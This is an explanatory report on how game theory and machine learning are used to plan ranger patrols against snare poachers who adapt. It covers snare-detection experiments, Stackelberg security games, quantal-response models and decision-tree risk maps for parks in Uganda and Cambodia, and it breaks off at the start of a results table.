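# Learned patrol strategies against poachers who adapt

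## Rangers, poachers and why patrols are a game

Learned patrol strategies are plans for ranger patrols that a computer works out from records of past patrols and poaching. Most protected areas have too few rangers to watch all of their land, so someone has to decide each week which places to patrol. Since about 2014, computer scientists have built programs that help with this decision. The programs use machine learning to estimate where poachers are likely to strike, and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, to decide where rangers should go. The decision is difficult because poachers can notice where rangers walk and go elsewhere.

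### Snares, parks and rangers

Most of the poaching these programs deal with is snaring. A snare is a noose that a hunter ties to a tree or post, usually beside an animal trail. It tightens when an animal puts its head or foot through it and pulls. African hunters now make the vast majority of their snares from wire, often stripped from fences or bicycles. *Snaring and wildlife wastage in Africa* (Denny, Coad and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from West and Central Africa in which a metre of wire, enough for several snares, cost about half a US dollar, while a rifle or shotgun cost between $50 and $600. Commercial hunters there commonly keep 60 to 100 snares set at a time, and a few keep 500 or more.

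A snare catches animals while its owner is away, so rangers who find one often cannot tell who set it. If they remove it, the owner loses a few cents' worth of wire and whatever the snare would have caught. Arrests are much rarer than snare finds. The Sheldrick Wildlife Trust's *Anti-Poaching Report* (2026) for August records 59 arrests while its teams in Kenya covered 30,578 kilometres, or roughly one arrest per 500 kilometres. So patrols usually threaten a snare hunter with the loss of his catch rather than arrest.

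Most of the rural Africans who snare animals and sell the meat also farm or fish on a small scale. Poaching for ivory and rhino horn is a different trade that continues too. Bega (2026), in *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025*, reports that poachers killed 230 rhinos in South Africa in the first eight months of 2026.

Nobody has counted the snares, but Denny and colleagues estimate that hunters probably set more than 40 million a year in Central Africa alone. They start from the lowest published figure for the weight of wildlife that hunters take there each year (1.6 million tonnes), multiply it by the share taken with snares (somewhere between 11% and 58%), and divide by the average weight of a snared animal, just under four kilograms. The result ranges from 44 million to 235 million. This calculation assumes one snare per animal. Including snares that caught nothing would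 raise the estimate, while allowing for snares that catch several animals in a year would lower it. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

Counts of the snares rangers remove are more reliable, though they depend on how hard the rangers looked. In 11 African protected areas, patrols removed 343,574 snares in the years with data between 1997 and 2023, about 4,900 per area per year. The average for 11 areas in Southeast Asia is nearly the same. Demi M (2025) reported in *Help Rangers Protect Endangered Cambodian Wildlife* that rangers in Cambodia's Cardamom rainforest removed 14,949 snares on 1,579 patrols between August and October 2025.

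The recurring examples in this report are Queen Elizabeth National Park and Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in eastern Cambodia. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) gives their sizes as about 2,500, 5,000 and 4,300 square kilometres. The Ugandan parks have elephants, hippos and lions, and rangers patrol them on foot. Srepok has elephants, leopards and banteng, a species of wild cattle. Poachers wiped out its tigers, which were last seen in 2007. Rangers there ride motorbikes, and in the wet season they cannot cross many of the rivers.

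Parks of this size commonly have between a few dozen and a few hundred rangers. Srepok had 72 when Xu and colleagues worked there, or one for every 60 square kilometres if all of them were on duty. Each patrol must return to its post, so rangers visit the land around the posts often and the far corners rarely. Some years later, The Star's *Snaring remains a threat to kingdom’s wildlife* (2022) quoted Cambodia's environment ministry as saying that endangered animals in Srepok were still declining because of snares, shotguns and hunting with hounds.

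### What rangers record and what they miss

In all three places rangers have logged their patrols in SMART, the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool, which nine conservation groups created in 2011. SMART is used at 1,200 sites in more than 100 countries, according to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026). Rangers record each animal, person, campsite, cut tree, snare, cartridge case or carcass on the spot. Each entry includes the GPS position, date, time, patrol leader's name and means of transport.

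To turn these entries into data a computer can learn from, Xu and colleagues divide each park into one-kilometre squares and time into three-month periods. For each square and period, they compute the patrol effort, meaning the kilometres rangers covered there, and note whether the rangers found any sign of poaching. A model can use this table to estimate the probability of poaching in each square, producing a risk map.

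The table is imprecise and incomplete before any learning starts. The software doesn't record patrol effort directly, so the researchers rebuild each route by joining successive GPS points. These points are typically half an hour apart, and a motorbike can travel far in that time, so the rebuilt route can differ from the real one. Many squares have never been patrolled.

Most parks also do little with the data they collect. Rony García of the Wildlife Conservation Society in Guatemala told Mongabay that "very few people are really analyzing what is happening there". The SMART software is merging with EarthRanger, a rival that shows rangers and animals on a live map, into a single product named SERCA. That affects two of the running examples, since Space for Giants' *Ten Years of EarthRanger* lists Uganda among the countries that have made EarthRanger their national standard.

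The largest problem with the data is imperfect detection. Rangers miss many snares, so a record of "nothing found" does not show that a place had none. To measure how many snares people miss, researchers in three field experiments hid harmless dummy snares and sent people to look for them.

*Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* (O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in Keo Seima, a sanctuary in the same Cambodian province as Srepok. Seven teams set 115 single snares or lines of snares in 22 one-kilometre squares. Two teams then searched each square, and each team walked about two kilometres. A single search found about 20% of the snares or lines, and both searches together found 30%. Individual teams found between 11% and 30%, but with numbers this small, the differences could be due to chance.

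In the same sanctuary, Ibbett, Milner-Gulland and Beale (2020), in *Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability*, varied the time spent searching. In plots 500 metres on a side, a team found about 8% of the snares in 15 minutes, 20% in an hour and 30% in an hour and a half. Three searches of every plot together missed 58% of the snares. The squares that Xu and colleagues use are four times as large, and a patrol that just crosses one covers about a kilometre in it, so an ordinary patrol probably finds a smaller share of the snares.

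The South African experiment in *Detecting wildlife poaching* (van Doormaal, Lemieux and colleagues, 2022) is closer to normal practice, because the rangers did not initially know about the study. On their standard patrols, they found 19% of the dummy snares close to their route. Volunteers who walked in a fixed pattern found 42% to 45% of the snares close to theirs.

The best estimate anyone can offer is therefore about a 10% to 40% chance of finding a given snare, depending on the place and the method. If the true figure is 20%, a patrol will report nothing four times out of five in a square that holds one snare. If the square holds five, and the chance of finding each is independent of the others, a patrol will still report nothing about one time in three. Rangers also find more snares where they search more, so a map of finds partly reflects where they choose to patrol.

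### Why a plan must allow for the poacher's reaction

Suppose a park has two valleys and one patrol team. The north valley has more animals, and last year's records show most of the snares there. A manager who relies on these records sends the team north every day. Within a few weeks the poachers notice and set their snares in the south. The team now finds little in the north, which looks like success, and it collects no new records from the south because it never goes there. The animals are no better off than before, and next year's risk map will be wrong in both valleys.

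A rough example shows what the manager could have done instead. Suppose a day's snaring is worth 10 to a hunter in the north and 6 in the south, but nothing in whichever valley the team is patrolling that day. If the team always goes north, the hunter goes south and earns 6. If the team goes north on five days in eight, picked at random, and south on the other three, the hunter can expect 3.75 in either valley and cannot do better. Real rangers would miss most of the snares in the valley they visited, so the example overstates their effect, but the same reasoning applies.

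In game theory, the hunter's move south is called his best response, the action that serves him best given what the rangers do. The random schedule is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each possible patrol instead of fixing one. A hunter can learn any fixed rota and work around it. He can also learn the odds in the five-in-eight schedule, but he still won't know where the team will be tomorrow.

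Patrols can deter later poaching or displace it. Deterrence is a fall in later poaching caused by earlier patrols, while displacement is poaching that moves to another place because of patrols. Snares disappear from the north valley either way, so only someone who also searches the south can tell the two apart. Only field evidence can show how much of either happens, and Ibbett and colleagues wrote in 2020 that little was known about whether removing snares deters hunters at all.

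This approach came to wildlife protection from airport security. In the 2000s researchers began to model the guarding of airports, and later of ports and trains, as Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a randomised protection plan and an attacker observes it before choosing where to strike. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) describe in *PAWS* how the idea moved to parks. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) was proposed in 2014 as a way to plan patrols against snares. Rangers tried it for three days in Queen Elizabeth that spring, and from September its developers worked with the conservation groups Panthera and Rimba in the forests of Malaysia. By 2019 Xu and colleagues had taken PAWS to Murchison Falls and Srepok and were planning to build it into SMART. Similar work on fisheries and logging appeared over the same years. Together these models are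 called green security games, which are repeated security games with many attackers who are not perfectly rational.

Work on poaching differs substantially from the airport work because it deals with repeated attacks by people who are not perfectly rational. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, point out that poachers are numerous, strike often, and generally do not study the guards at length beforehand. Poaching also produces far more data to learn from than attacks on airports do.

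### Three ways in which poachers adapt

Adaptation here means any change in poachers' behaviour in response to patrols. It takes three quite different forms, and a method that works against one may fail against another.

The simplest way poachers adapt is by changing where they set their snares. A poacher sees the pattern of patrols and picks the places where it leaves him the best prospects, as the hunter in the two valleys did. This happens within days, and a planner can allow for it in advance by working out how the poacher would respond to each possible plan and choosing the plan with the best outcome. That calculation is only as good as the planner's idea of what poachers want and how much they notice. Fang and colleagues assume that the poacher can observe the probabilities behind the patrols, which is a generous assumption for a farmer who visits his snares between other jobs.

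Poaching also shifts over months. Hunters who keep losing snares in one kind of place try another, so a model trained on last year's records reflects how hunters behaved before they met this year's patrols. De Nittis and Trovò similarly report that, across repeated rounds, attackers who had succeeded at one kind of target tended to choose similar ones in the next round, while those who had failed tended to avoid similar targets.

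Outside the laboratory such shifts are hard to see, because seasons and animal movements also change the pattern. *The effect of warning signs on the presence of snare traps* gives a small example from a Ugandan rainforest. In an area with warning signs, patrols found snares on a smaller share of days in the second year than in the first, while in an area without signs the share did not change. The study compared only one area of each kind, so the evidence is weak, and the drop could also mean that hunters had moved or hidden their snares better.

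Patrol records show hunters' movements only through what rangers happen to find. Emogor (2025), in *How can we … use machine learning to enhance anti-poaching measures?*, describes a more direct approach near Cross River National Park in Nigeria, where he and his colleagues have given hunters 120 handheld GPS units. They hope that overlaying the hunters' tracks on the rangers' will show how hunters react when a patrol is nearby.

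Finally, an opponent might mislead the defender's model. A group of poachers might leave a few easily found snares in a valley with little game, or stay out of one with plenty for a season, so that the model learns the wrong pattern from the records and patrols move to where the poachers want them. The poachers are then shaping the data used for the next plan as well as reacting to the current one. To do this, they have to know that the records are used to plan patrols, give up some catch now for a better one later, and trust other hunters in the area not to spoil the trick or take the benefit. An organised group that hunts for ivory or horn in the same park year after year might find this worthwhile, but a farmer with sixty snares has little reason to try.

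## Setting up the game and computing a patrol mix

A short calculation gives the five-in-eight schedule for the two valleys, and it also works for a park with thousands of places to protect. Its inputs are a list of the places, an estimate of what each is worth to a poacher, and the number of patrol teams.

### Targets, coverage and payoffs

Game theorists call each place a target. In PAWS, Fang and colleagues treat every one-kilometre grid cell as a target and usually base the poacher's reward there on the density of animals. The coverage of a target is the probability that a patrol protects it on a given day. If a park has one team that can protect one target a day, the coverages of all its targets add up to at most 1.

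Each target has four payoffs. The poacher gets a reward if he strikes where there is no patrol and a penalty if he strikes where there is one. The rangers get a reward for being in the right place and a penalty for being elsewhere. At a target with coverage c, reward R and penalty P, the poacher can expect

(1 − c) × R + c × P

and the rangers' expected payoff has the same form with their own numbers. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, ask only one thing more of a security game: a patrol at a target must always help the defender and hurt the attacker. The two sides don't have to want opposite things. A hunter may care most about a valley full of antelope while the rangers care most about the one with the last leopards.

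Working with coverage also makes the problem small enough to solve. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten teams on 100 targets, and a mixed strategy needs a probability for each of them. In *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) showed that 100 coverage numbers are enough, because the payoffs depend only on whether the target under attack has a patrol. They also proved that the teams can achieve any set of coverage numbers within their capacity by mixing assignments. The proof assumes that any team can go to any target. But ranger patrols start and end at a post, so the cell around the post gets coverage whether it needs it or not, and a park may be unable to achieve the ideal coverage.

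### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

A patrol plan and a rule for how the poacher responds to any plan form a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if three conditions hold. The poacher's response to every plan is the best one for him. Given his responses, no other plan would give the rangers a higher payoff. When two targets are equally good for him, he picks the one the rangers prefer.

The assumption that the poacher breaks ties in the rangers' favor makes little difference, because the rangers can usually make him strictly prefer the target they want by moving a little coverage away from it. The assumption ensures that an optimal plan exists mathematically.

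Take the two valleys again, worth 10 in the north and 6 in the south, and add a third in the west worth 2. A hunter gets a valley's value times one minus its coverage, there is one team, and the rangers lose whatever he gains. Kiekintveld and colleagues' procedure starts with no patrols anywhere and adds coverage where the hunter would most like to go:

1. With no patrols he goes north, for 10. Coverage of 0.4 brings the north down to 6, level with the south, and leaves 0.6 to spend.
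2. From here both valleys have to fall together, or he will simply switch to the better one. Lowering both by one point takes 0.1 of coverage in the north and about 0.17 in the south. The remaining 0.6 lowers both by 2.25, to 3.75.
3. The west is worth only 2 to him with no patrols at all, so coverage there would be a waste. It would start to matter only if north and south both fell to 2, which would take nearly one and a half teams.

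The north ends up with coverage of 0.625 and the south with 0.375. These are the five days in eight and three in eight of the earlier example, which the third valley leaves unchanged. Other plans that a manager might think of do worse:

| Plan | North | South | West | Most the hunter can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal mix | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 3.75 |
| In proportion to value | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 4.44 |
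| Always north | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6.67 |

Patrolling in proportion to value spends one day in nine on a valley that no careful poacher would choose, which leaves fewer days for the north. Splitting the days equally is worse than always patrolling the north.

The calculation did not need the rangers' own values, because in this example the two sides want exactly opposite things. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that, as long as teams are free to leave out any place they could protect, every equilibrium plan for the rangers minimizes the poacher's best payoff, even if the rangers rank the places quite differently. So a planner mostly needs to know what places are worth to poachers, and mistakes about that directly affect the plan. If the south is really worth 8, the optimal mix in the table lets a poacher take 5 there, while a planner who knew the true value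 could have held him to 4.44. Planners can guard against such errors by preparing for the worst case.

This also assumes that a patrol finds every snare in the valley it visits. Field experiments suggest that it finds one in five. At that rate, a team that goes north every day still leaves the hunter with 8, which is more than he could get in an unpatrolled south. He stays in the north whatever the rangers do, so their best plan is to go there every day. In this example, randomising helps only once a visit removes more than 40% of the north's value. Snares left out for a week may face several searches, which makes them more likely to be found. Still, the case for a random schedule is much weaker where rangers find few of the snares they walk past, and the textbook version of the game leaves this out.

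### Poachers who choose imperfectly

So far the hunter never makes a mistake. Under coverage in proportion to value, he can expect 4.44 in the north and 4.00 in the south, and he goes north every time. Few people weigh up options that exactly. Quantal response is a model in which better options are chosen more often but not always. If U(i) is the expected payoff at target i, the probability that the poacher picks it is

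q(i) = exp(λ·U(i)) / Σ exp(λ·U(j))

where the sum runs over all the targets j. The rationality parameter λ sets how sharply he tells good from bad. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows his choice approaches the best response.

Under the optimal mix, the hunter's expected payoffs in the north, south and west valleys are 3.75, 3.75 and 2. With λ = 1 the three exponentials are about 42.5, 42.5 and 7.4, so the hunter goes north with probability 0.46, south with 0.46 and west with 0.08. With λ = 0.1 the probabilities are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, close to a random pick. The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. Measuring the same catch in units a tenth the size makes every payoff ten times larger, so λ has to be ten times smaller to describe the same hunter. A value from one park can therefore be used in another only after matching the payoff scales.

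Rangers who think a hunter is careless can try to exploit that carelessness. Against a hunter with λ = 0.1, the best coverage is about 0.79 in the north, 0.21 in the south and none in the west, because a hunter who strikes almost at random does the most damage in the richest valley. The next table shows what the hunter can expect under that plan and under the optimal mix, depending on how he actually behaves.

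| How the hunter really chooses | Optimal mix | Plan made for λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 3.23 | 3.11 |
| λ = 1 | 3.61 | 4.42 |
| Best response | 3.75 | 4.74 |

The rangers gain 0.12 if they guess the hunter's behaviour correctly, but can lose 0.99 if they guess wrong. The optimal mix limits their loss to 3.75 whatever the hunter does, as long as the values are right. If they rely on any behavioural model instead, they may lose less than 3.75 but risk losing more.

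*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested how carelessly people choose in practice by asking online workers to open one of eight gates while guards stood behind three of them. The players saw the coverage, reward and penalty at each gate and earned a cent per point. Their choices gave a λ of 0.55, compared with 0.76 from an earlier experiment. Plans that used either value performed about equally well, and both beat the plan for a perfectly rational attacker, with statistical significance in six of seven sets of payoffs. The plan in the valley example also changes little in this range. Planning for λ = 1 instead of a perfect best response only moves the north's coverage from 0.625 to 0.64.

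The model that PAWS adopted departs further from textbook rationality. SUQR (subjective utility quantal response) comes from Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. It keeps the quantal response formula but replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum:

U = w1 × coverage + w2 × reward + w3 × penalty

An expected payoff multiplies each outcome by its probability, whereas SUQR takes a weighted sum of the three numbers. People may well decide in a similarly crude way. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from ten gate games with 33 players, then tested the model on 100 other sets of payoffs. SUQR's predictions fitted the players' choices in 51% of these sets, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to the sum didn't help (44%).

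The same team had 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit play the game, as stand-ins for a more serious adversary. The experts played slightly closer to perfectly than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 against 0.77 in the plain quantal response model. The SUQR plan, still using the workers' weights, did better against the experts than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

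The weights vary, though. The experts' choices gave −11.0, 0.54 and 0.35, while those of online workers playing a larger game, with 24 targets and nine guards, gave −15.29, 0.53 and 0.34. Refitting the weights for the larger game improved the SUQR plan's results against a rival method that limits the defender's losses without modelling the attacker. With the old weights, the SUQR plan won significantly in eight sets of payoffs and lost in three. With the new ones, it won in eleven and lost in one. Since the weights changed between an eight-gate game and a 24-gate game, they will presumably also change between a laboratory and a park.

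With the eight-gate weights, SUQR predicts that under the optimal mix the hunter in the valley example makes 87% of his visits to the poor western valley, about 10% to the south and 4% to the north. Plain quantal response with λ = 1 put 8% in the west. Under the SUQR weights, an extra point of reward makes up for less than four percentage points of coverage, so an area without patrols attracts more visits than even the richest valley. Part of this result is an artefact, because the players faced a stated penalty if a guard caught them, while the hunter in the example loses only his catch and so should fear patrols less. The two models still differ about tenfold on the west's share of visits under the same patrol plan, which changes where to look for snares, and only real patrol records can show which is closer.

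De Nittis and Trovò recount that SUQR also failed when researchers fitted it to a repeated poaching game with human players. The weight on coverage came out positive in every experiment, as if players were drawn to patrols, although they were choosing targets with moderate to very low coverage. The researchers repaired the model by first transforming the coverage probabilities, so that modeled players underestimate low and medium coverage and overestimate high coverage.

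### Many poachers over many months

The game so far has one poacher, who strikes once and knows the patrol plan. Fang, Stone and Tambe introduced the green security game in *When Security Games Go Green* (2015). It runs over many rounds, each perhaps a month long. At the start of a round, the rangers choose a mixed strategy. Every day they draw an assignment from it at random, and every poacher picks one target using SUQR, with weights that may differ between poachers.

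The main change is that poachers respond to a belief about coverage, which is a weighted average of the rangers' current plan and their plans in recent months, with weights that add up to 1. If the current plan has a weight of 1, this is the ordinary Stackelberg game. In another case, the current plan might have a weight of 0.25 and last month's 0.75. If the rangers patrolled the northern valley every day last month but haven't been there this month, poachers believe its coverage is 0.75 and stay away.

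Rangers can use that delay. The paper's example has two equally good areas and a ranger who stops all snaring wherever she is. She split her time evenly last year, and if she carries on she catches half the snares. Suppose the poachers choose again every two weeks based on what they last saw. If she guards only the first area for two weeks, she still catches half the snares, because the poachers expect an even split. They then all move to the second area, and so does she, and she catches everything. She catches 75% over the month. The poachers will adapt again, so she has to keep planning ahead.

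For the valleys worth 10 and 6, the delay helps the patrol even more, and a mistake about it does even more harm. If all hunters respond only to last month's plan, a team that alternates monthly between north and south will always be where they are, and the hunters will get nothing. But a hunter who notices the alternation can go to the other valley each month and earn 6 and 10 in turn, an average of 8, compared with at most 3.75 in expectation under the fixed random mix.

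Fang and colleagues propose two ways to plan in this game. In the first, the rangers work out the best plan for the next few months, carry out its first month, and then plan again. This can lead them to keep postponing a success until the game ends. For example, they might guard the less valuable area this month to set up a large success next month, then find next month that the same opportunity lies another month ahead and put the success off again. Giving less weight to future months can prevent this. In the second, the rangers repeat a fixed cycle of plans. If poachers respond only to last month's plan and the game is long, the best cycle of M months achieves at least about 1 − 1/M of the best possible result, on a normalised scale. A four-month cycle therefore guarantees roughly three quarters of the best possible result, but this drops to half if poachers remember two months.

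In simulations with 100 poachers, ten targets, four teams and 100 rounds, planning two months ahead clearly beat planning for one month when the current plan had a weight below 0.5 in the poachers' beliefs. With a weight of 1, planning further ahead gained nothing because there was no delay to exploit. Two-month cycles also gained almost nothing against poachers who averaged the previous two months equally. When the planner assumed a memory of three months but the true memory was four, poachers could exploit the plan. Assuming too long a memory was safer, since the plan still beat the one-month methods when the true memory was one or two months.

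These gains came from simulated poachers who all followed the formula with the same memory, and the planner knew the formula. The paper leaves estimating memory from attack data to later work, but it does address how to estimate the SUQR weights. Because snares are anonymous, rangers may have one data point per poacher, and fitting weights separately to each snare gives absurd extremes. For example, a single snare in the better-guarded of two areas would imply a poacher who always seeks out patrols. Fang and colleagues instead start from a spread of plausible weights and update it with each month's finds. In the simulations, this came close to the result of knowing the true weights. The task is much harder with real records, because rangers miss most of the snares.

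### What poachers can see

Every model so far assumes that poachers learn something about the patrol plan, even if late. Patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park give partial evidence on whether real poachers do.

Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, examined 89,491 observations that rangers there recorded between 2010 and 2016. Only 2,063 of them, about 2.3%, were of poaching, and just 111, about one in 800, were direct sightings of poachers. Poachers were arrested or fined in 54 of those sightings and got away in the rest. Poachers might see rangers without being seen, which the records would not show. But the two sides are rarely in the same place at the same time, and Xu and colleagues argue that poachers mostly find out about a patrol when they come back and their snares are gone.

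If that is right, past snare finds should deter poachers more than past kilometres walked. The team estimated how the chance of finding poaching in a square depends on each measure of past patrolling, allowing for the rangers' effort at the time. The link with past finds was stronger in six of eight comparisons across Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls. This support is weaker than it appears, because all three sets of estimates for Murchison Falls are nearly identical to sets for Queen Elizabeth, to the second decimal place in most cases. That would be a strange coincidence for two different parks, so the eight comparisons may not be independent evidence. Past finds also depend partly on how attractive a square is to poachers, so they are an imperfect measure of what poachers noticed.

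Even a very attentive hunter would struggle to learn a patrol mix this way. If he knew for certain each day whether the team had been in the north valley, he would still need about 200 days to distinguish the optimal coverage of 0.625 from 0.56, the coverage in proportion to value. A hunter who only counts missing snares would need longer, because he can't detect patrols that miss his snares. He can tell a valley with daily patrols from one with none, so hunters probably react to rough impressions that build up over months. This fits the 2015 model better than the original Stackelberg assumption. It also suggests that hunters have long memories, which would make it harder for rangers to benefit from switching plans every month.

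The optimal mix depends less on whether hunters observe the patrols than one might expect. In the valley example, a hunter who knows the coverage exactly can expect 3.75, and one who knows nothing can't expect more. The rangers might do better against uninformed hunters with a different strategy, though. If those hunters all go north out of habit, a team that always goes north would leave them with nothing, at least until they notice.

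Korzhyk and colleagues studied when this safety carries over to games in which the two sides' goals aren't exactly opposed. They compared Stackelberg plans with Nash equilibria, in which the players choose at the same time and neither can gain by changing plan alone. They proved that if a team can always protect fewer places than its schedule allows, every Stackelberg plan is also a Nash plan, so the defender doesn't have to know whether anyone is watching. This can fail when schedules are rigid. In one of their examples, a single team must protect targets in fixed pairs, and the best Stackelberg plan sends it half the time to a pair that no attacker wants. Those patrols help only if the attacker sees the resulting gap in coverage and goes for the target the defender minds least. Foot patrols are similarly rigid, since rangers can't sensibly walk through a cell and leave its snares alone.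 But such failures were extremely rare in randomly generated games with rigid schedules.

They were much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once. Snare hunters can do this, because someone with sixty snares can spread them over several valleys in one day. If hunters and rangers also value the valleys differently, a plan that is best against hunters who watch the patrols may be poor against hunters who don't.

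## Learning poachers' behaviour from patrol records

The patrol game needs a rule for how poachers respond to patrols. The SUQR weights described so far came from people choosing gates on a screen. Since 2016, the researchers behind PAWS have fitted such rules to records of what rangers found in parks, mostly Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls. These records were much harder to learn from than data from laboratory games.

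### From patrol logs to training data

Xu and colleagues followed a typical procedure. They start from their table of one-kilometre cells and three-month periods, and describe each cell with about 20 features. Most of these never change: elevation, forest cover, animal density, plant growth, and the distances to the nearest river, road, village, patrol post and park boundary. One does change, the number of kilometres that rangers covered in the cell during the previous period, and it is included so that the model can learn whether patrols deter poachers. They leave out the current period's patrol effort because nobody knows in advance exactly how far rangers will walk in each cell.

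The model learns to predict a label, which is 1 for a cell and period with a find and 0 for one without. Xu and colleagues train on three years of records and test on the fourth. Six years of records gave them the following data:

| Park | Rows | Rows with a find | Share with a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 18,254 | 2,602 | 14.3% |
| Queen Elizabeth | 19,864 | 937 | 4.7% |
| Srepok | 43,269 | 155 | 0.36% |
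| Srepok, dry season only | 30,569 | 76 | 0.25% |

They modelled Srepok's dry season separately, in two-month periods, after rangers explained how much the seasons matter there. The resulting maps showed higher predicted risk in the north during the dry season and in the south during the rains, which matched the rangers' experience.

### Four faults in the data

**Patrols rarely find signs of poaching.** In Srepok's dry season, 76 finds in six years leave about 38 for a three-year training set and 13 for a test year. A model that predicted no poaching anywhere would be right 99.75% of the time but useless to rangers. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017), an ordinary logistic regression fitted to records from Queen Elizabeth predicted no attacks at all. The usual remedy is to leave out many of the records without finds during training, which improved Xu and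 colleagues' accuracy in Srepok by 15% on average.

**Empty rows are unreliable.** Rangers miss many snares, and in all the parks the share of rows with a find rises with patrol effort. A model that treats every empty row as free of snares therefore learns that lightly patrolled places are safe. Missed snares also make testing difficult, because two cells with identical features and similar patrols can have opposite labels. Kar and colleagues removed such contradictions, about 10% of the data, from their test sets, which probably inflates their scores.

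Patrols cover Murchison Falls unevenly. The park has 4,613 cells, so one row per cell for each three-month period over six years would make about 110,000 rows. The dataset has 18,254, presumably because rangers entered a typical cell in only about one period in six. Rangers have rarely gone to the southeast, which has few patrol posts and few large mammals, so a model's risk estimates there depend on data from similar places. The test data have the same gaps, so a test score measures accuracy only in the cells that rangers visit. Checking the rest would require sending patrols there.

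Poaching patterns change over time as parks hire rangers, prices for illegal wildlife products rise, and loggers open up new areas. Srepok, for example, had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. Xu and colleagues had up to 18 years of records per park but used only the latest few years, because older records predicted future poaching less well. Dropping old records keeps a model up to date, but it also discards most of the few signs of poaching that rangers have found.

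### Separating poaching from detection

Patrol records that show no poaching are unreliable because rangers can miss the signs. Occupancy models, which ecologists developed to estimate where animals live when surveyors miss many of them, account for this. An occupancy model estimates the probability r that poachers used a cell during a period and the probability p that one patrol finds a sign if they did. It assumes that rangers never report poaching that did not happen, and that each patrol's chance of finding a sign is independent of the other patrols' results.

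For a cell that rangers visited several times, the probability of the record they brought back is then

(1 − r) × [1 if every visit found nothing, otherwise 0] + r × (the product over visits of p for a find and 1 − p for no find)

The first part covers the case in which there was no poaching, so rangers could not have found any on their visits. The second covers poaching that rangers found on some visits and missed on others.

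Suppose the probability r that poachers use a cell is 0.3, and the probability p that rangers detect poaching there on one visit is 0.2, roughly the rate in the dummy-snare experiments. The probability that rangers find nothing in three visits is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8³, or about 0.85. Of this, 0.7 comes from cells without poaching and 0.15 from poaching that rangers missed, so after three empty visits there is still an 18% chance (0.15 divided by 0.85) that poachers used the cell. One empty visit lowers the chance only from 30% to 26%, while ten would lower it to about 4%. A model that recorded the cell as "no poaching" would put the chance at zero in every case.

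Fitting the model means finding the values of r and p, as functions of each cell's features and patrol effort, that make the whole set of records most probable. One visit per cell is not enough, because the chance of a find is then r × p, and an r of 0.3 with a p of 0.2 fits exactly as well as an r of 0.6 with a p of 0.1. Repeated visits separate the two, because a higher p produces more cells with several finds. But rangers remove the snares they find, so a second find is less likely than the model assumes. This probably makes the estimate of p too low and that of r too high.

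### From SUQR to decision trees

Early PAWS used SUQR, which weights coverage, reward and penalty. This model had several weaknesses in parks: it assumed that rangers see every sign of poaching, treated each period as independent of the last, required the number of poachers as an input, and used only three or four features of a place. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016) set out to fix these weaknesses in *CAPTURE*.

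CAPTURE has an attack layer, which estimates r, and a detection layer, which estimates p. The attack layer takes a weighted sum of the cell's features, the rangers' coverage and whether poachers struck there in the previous period, then converts the sum into a probability. Since the true attacks are hidden, the computer alternates between estimating where attacks probably happened and refitting the weights to those estimates.

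In one fitted model of poaching of animals other than elephant, buffalo and hippo, an attack in the previous season multiplied the odds of another by about 70. Full patrol coverage, compared with none, cut the odds by about three quarters. Poachers' habits therefore mattered far more in this model than their reaction to patrols.

CAPTURE also lacks a useful property of SUQR. SUQR's probabilities add up to 1 across the park, so extra coverage in one cell shifts predicted visits to others. CAPTURE calculates each cell separately, so it doesn't need to know how many poachers there are, but poaching that patrols drive out of one cell disappears from its predictions instead of moving to other cells.

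Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen row with a find a higher score than a randomly chosen row without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth, CAPTURE averaged about 0.75, against 0.58 for SUQR. Without the link to previous attacks, CAPTURE scored 0.71.

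These scores measured predictions of what rangers would find, given where they patrolled. Kar and colleagues wanted to forecast where poachers would strike next, and CAPTURE did badly at that. Its attack layer used the rangers' coverage in the period it was predicting, which is not known when making a forecast. It also sometimes gave 80% of the park an attack probability close to 100%. Fitting assesses only the combined output of the two layers, so a low p can offset an r that is far too high, as in the single-visit example. Training took about six hours on a computing cluster, which Ugandan rangers did not have.

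Their replacement, INTERCEPT, uses decision trees instead of the behavioural model. Each tree classifies a cell through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and INTERCEPT takes the majority vote of five trees. One is a standard tree. Two are trained a second time with an extra feature that marks cells next to several predicted attacks, so that they can detect hot spots. The last two are penalised less for false alarms, because rangers may have missed a snare in a cell where they recorded none.

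Kar and colleagues compared 41 kinds of model. The table gives precision, the share of flagged cells where rangers found poaching, and recall, the share of cells with recorded poaching that the model flagged. The last column is recall squared divided by the share of all cells flagged, a score designed for data in which records of no poaching are unreliable. A model that flags the whole park scores 1.

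| Model and test year | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
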